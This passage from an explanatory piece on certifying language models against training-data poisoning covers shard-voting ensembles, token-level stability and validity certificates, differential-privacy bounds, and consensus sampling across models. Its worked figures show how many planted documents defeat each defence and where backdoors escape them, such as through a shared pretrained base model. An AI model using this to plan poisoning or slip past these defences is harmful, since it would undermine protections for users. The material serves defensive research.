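In practice, the vote would probably withstand many more than 250 planted documents. The hash would spread 250 so thinly that only about 200 of the 501 models would train on at least one, and few would train on more than two. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to install a backdoor in any model. An attacker would need about 50,000 to put even 100 in each of the 501 shards. But nobody has run those experiments on models as small as 26 million parameters.

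Rare subjects are a bigger problem. If 300 documents mention a subject, at least 201 of the 501 models are trained on none of them and have no basis for an answer, so the vote can be unanimous only by luck. These are also the subjects an attacker can poison with the fewest documents.

Unanimity leaves no room for error, so suppose the developer makes 1,001 shards and asks a question with two possible answers. If 901 models are right and 100 are wrong, the lead is 801 and the certificate covers 400 changes. If 701 are right and 300 wrong, the lead is 401 and the certificate covers only 200, which is not enough for 250 planted documents. In general, if w models are wrong,

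changes covered = 500 − w

Nobody has to tell natural noise from poison, but both reduce the same margin of protection. Each model misled by honest mistakes reduces it by exactly as much as one planted document does.

Wrong votes weaken the certificate less when they are scattered than when they agree, just as scattered errors do less damage in training. If the 300 wrong models are spread evenly over 30 false founding years, each false year gets 10 votes. The true year then leads by 691, so the certificate covers 345 changes.

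The share of models that are wrong can be lower than the error rate in the documents, because the majority in a shard corrects most of the individual mistakes. The 4,750 honest documents about the firm would put about five in each of the 1,001 shards. Suppose each model reported the more common of two years in its own shard, and 17.7% of the honest documents gave the same wrong year. By chance, about 70 shards would produce the wrong answer, and the certificate would cover about 430 changes, more than if 17.7% of the models were wrong.

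But a real model with 13 million parameters, the most that 260 million tokens would support, might not retain anything about the firm after training on five pages about it. The certificate is also very conservative. If the developer counted years in the whole corpus, an attacker would need 3,071 documents to change the answer. The guaranteed figure is only about 430 because the certificate assumes that every planted document takes over a whole shard.

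### Certificates for generated text

A classifier gives one answer from a short list, but a language model writes a sequence of tokens, and changing one token can change all the later ones. Two models may also word the same answer differently. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means that no token of the response changes. Validity means that the attacker can't make the system produce a particular harmful output, though the wording may change.

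Suppose 1,001 models vote on the next token. The leading token gets 400 votes, two others get 350 and 250, and the attacker's token gets one. The leader is 50 votes ahead, so stability holds for 24 changes. The attacker's token needs at least 250 changes to win, with 150 votes taken from the leader and 100 from the runner-up. That leaves the other three tokens with 250 votes each and the attacker's token with 251, so validity holds for 249 changes.

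Validity fits targeted poisoning better than stability does. A user who asks about the firm only cares that the reply doesn't give the attacker's year, not how it is phrased. Honest disagreement spread over several harmless answers also weakens stability much more than validity.

To extend this to a whole sentence, the models vote on the first token, add the winning token to the text, then vote on the next one. The guarantee for the sequence is the smallest guarantee at any position. The models can also vote on several tokens at a time, which saves work when certifying validity, but long phrases split the vote because few models produce exactly the same words.

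Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a system that chooses which software tool to call for each request. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each shard. For the median test request, the certificate covered 249 changes, or 0.5% of the training data, which is close to the maximum possible with 500 models. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model.

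On a single graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the models in parallel would bring the time back down but require hundreds of processors. Adjusting only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 changes.

A second experiment split data that teaches models which replies people prefer into only 20 shards, so the certificates could cover no more than nine changes. Yet when Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the data with an existing attack, voting reduced the highest attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. As with the images, the measured protection was much greater than the proven protection.

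These certificates cover only fine-tuning and other training after pretraining. All 500 models in the tool experiment started as copies of the same pretrained model. If poisoned web text had planted a backdoor in that model, every copy could inherit it, and all 500 might vote for the attacker's output. The certificate would still be correct, because it covers only the fine-tuning data.

### Limiting the influence of each document

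A non-exhaustive search found no ensemble of language models pretrained on separate shards of a web corpus to obtain certificates. The closest thing to a guarantee at that scale comes from differential privacy, which researchers developed to stop models from revealing personal information. During training, the developer limits how far any one example can move the parameters and adds random noise to the updates. This guarantees that adding or removing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most eᵇ, where b is the privacy budget, though there is usually a tiny extra probability that this bound fails.

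Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that the same guarantee limits poisoning. An attacker who changes k examples can apply the factor k times, so

probability of the attacker's outcome ≤ e^(kb) × its probability without the attack

The protection therefore weakens exponentially as the number of planted documents grows. Ma and colleagues designed attacks on two kinds of private learner and found that they worked with enough poison, but were less effective than the formula allows. Either better attacks exist or the true protection is stronger than the proof guarantees.

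*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with a billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start of pretraining. The training set had 13 trillion tokens, and b was at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. One planted sequence can then make an outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. If the outcome had a probability of one in a million without the attack, six sequences could raise it to at most 16%, and with seven the formula allows any probability. The guarantee is therefore far too weak to limit an attack with 250 documents. To keep 250 sequences from more than doubling a probability, b would have to be below 0.003.

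Repetition weakens the guarantee further. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeat of a sequence counts separately. A long document may also fill more than one sequence.

Even this limited protection reduced the model's performance to about that of ordinary models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for a newer Google model of the same size without differential privacy. The two models differ in other ways, but a large loss on obscure facts is what we would expect from Feldman's theorem, since the method limits what a model can learn from any one page.

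### Comparing separately trained models

A developer with access to several finished models can also compare them when answering a prompt. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a method that requires neither retraining nor the ability to recognise harmful outputs. It assumes that at least s of the models are safe, but the developer need not know which.

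The program picks a model at random, has it write a response, and calculates how likely each model was to write that response. It accepts the response with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest likelihoods divided by the average of all the likelihoods. If it rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models.

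Suppose one of three models has a backdoor and writes a harmful command 90% of the time when the trigger appears, while the other two write it one time in a million. If s = 2 and R = 10, the chance that the method outputs the command is at most one in 100,000. The attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least two of the three models to defeat the method.

The main difficulty is that even harmless models often assign very different probabilities to the same long response, so the program may frequently return no answer. The models must also be safe for independent reasons, but developers who start from Common Crawl may all train on the same 250 planted documents, and models that share a backdoor would assign similar probabilities to its output.
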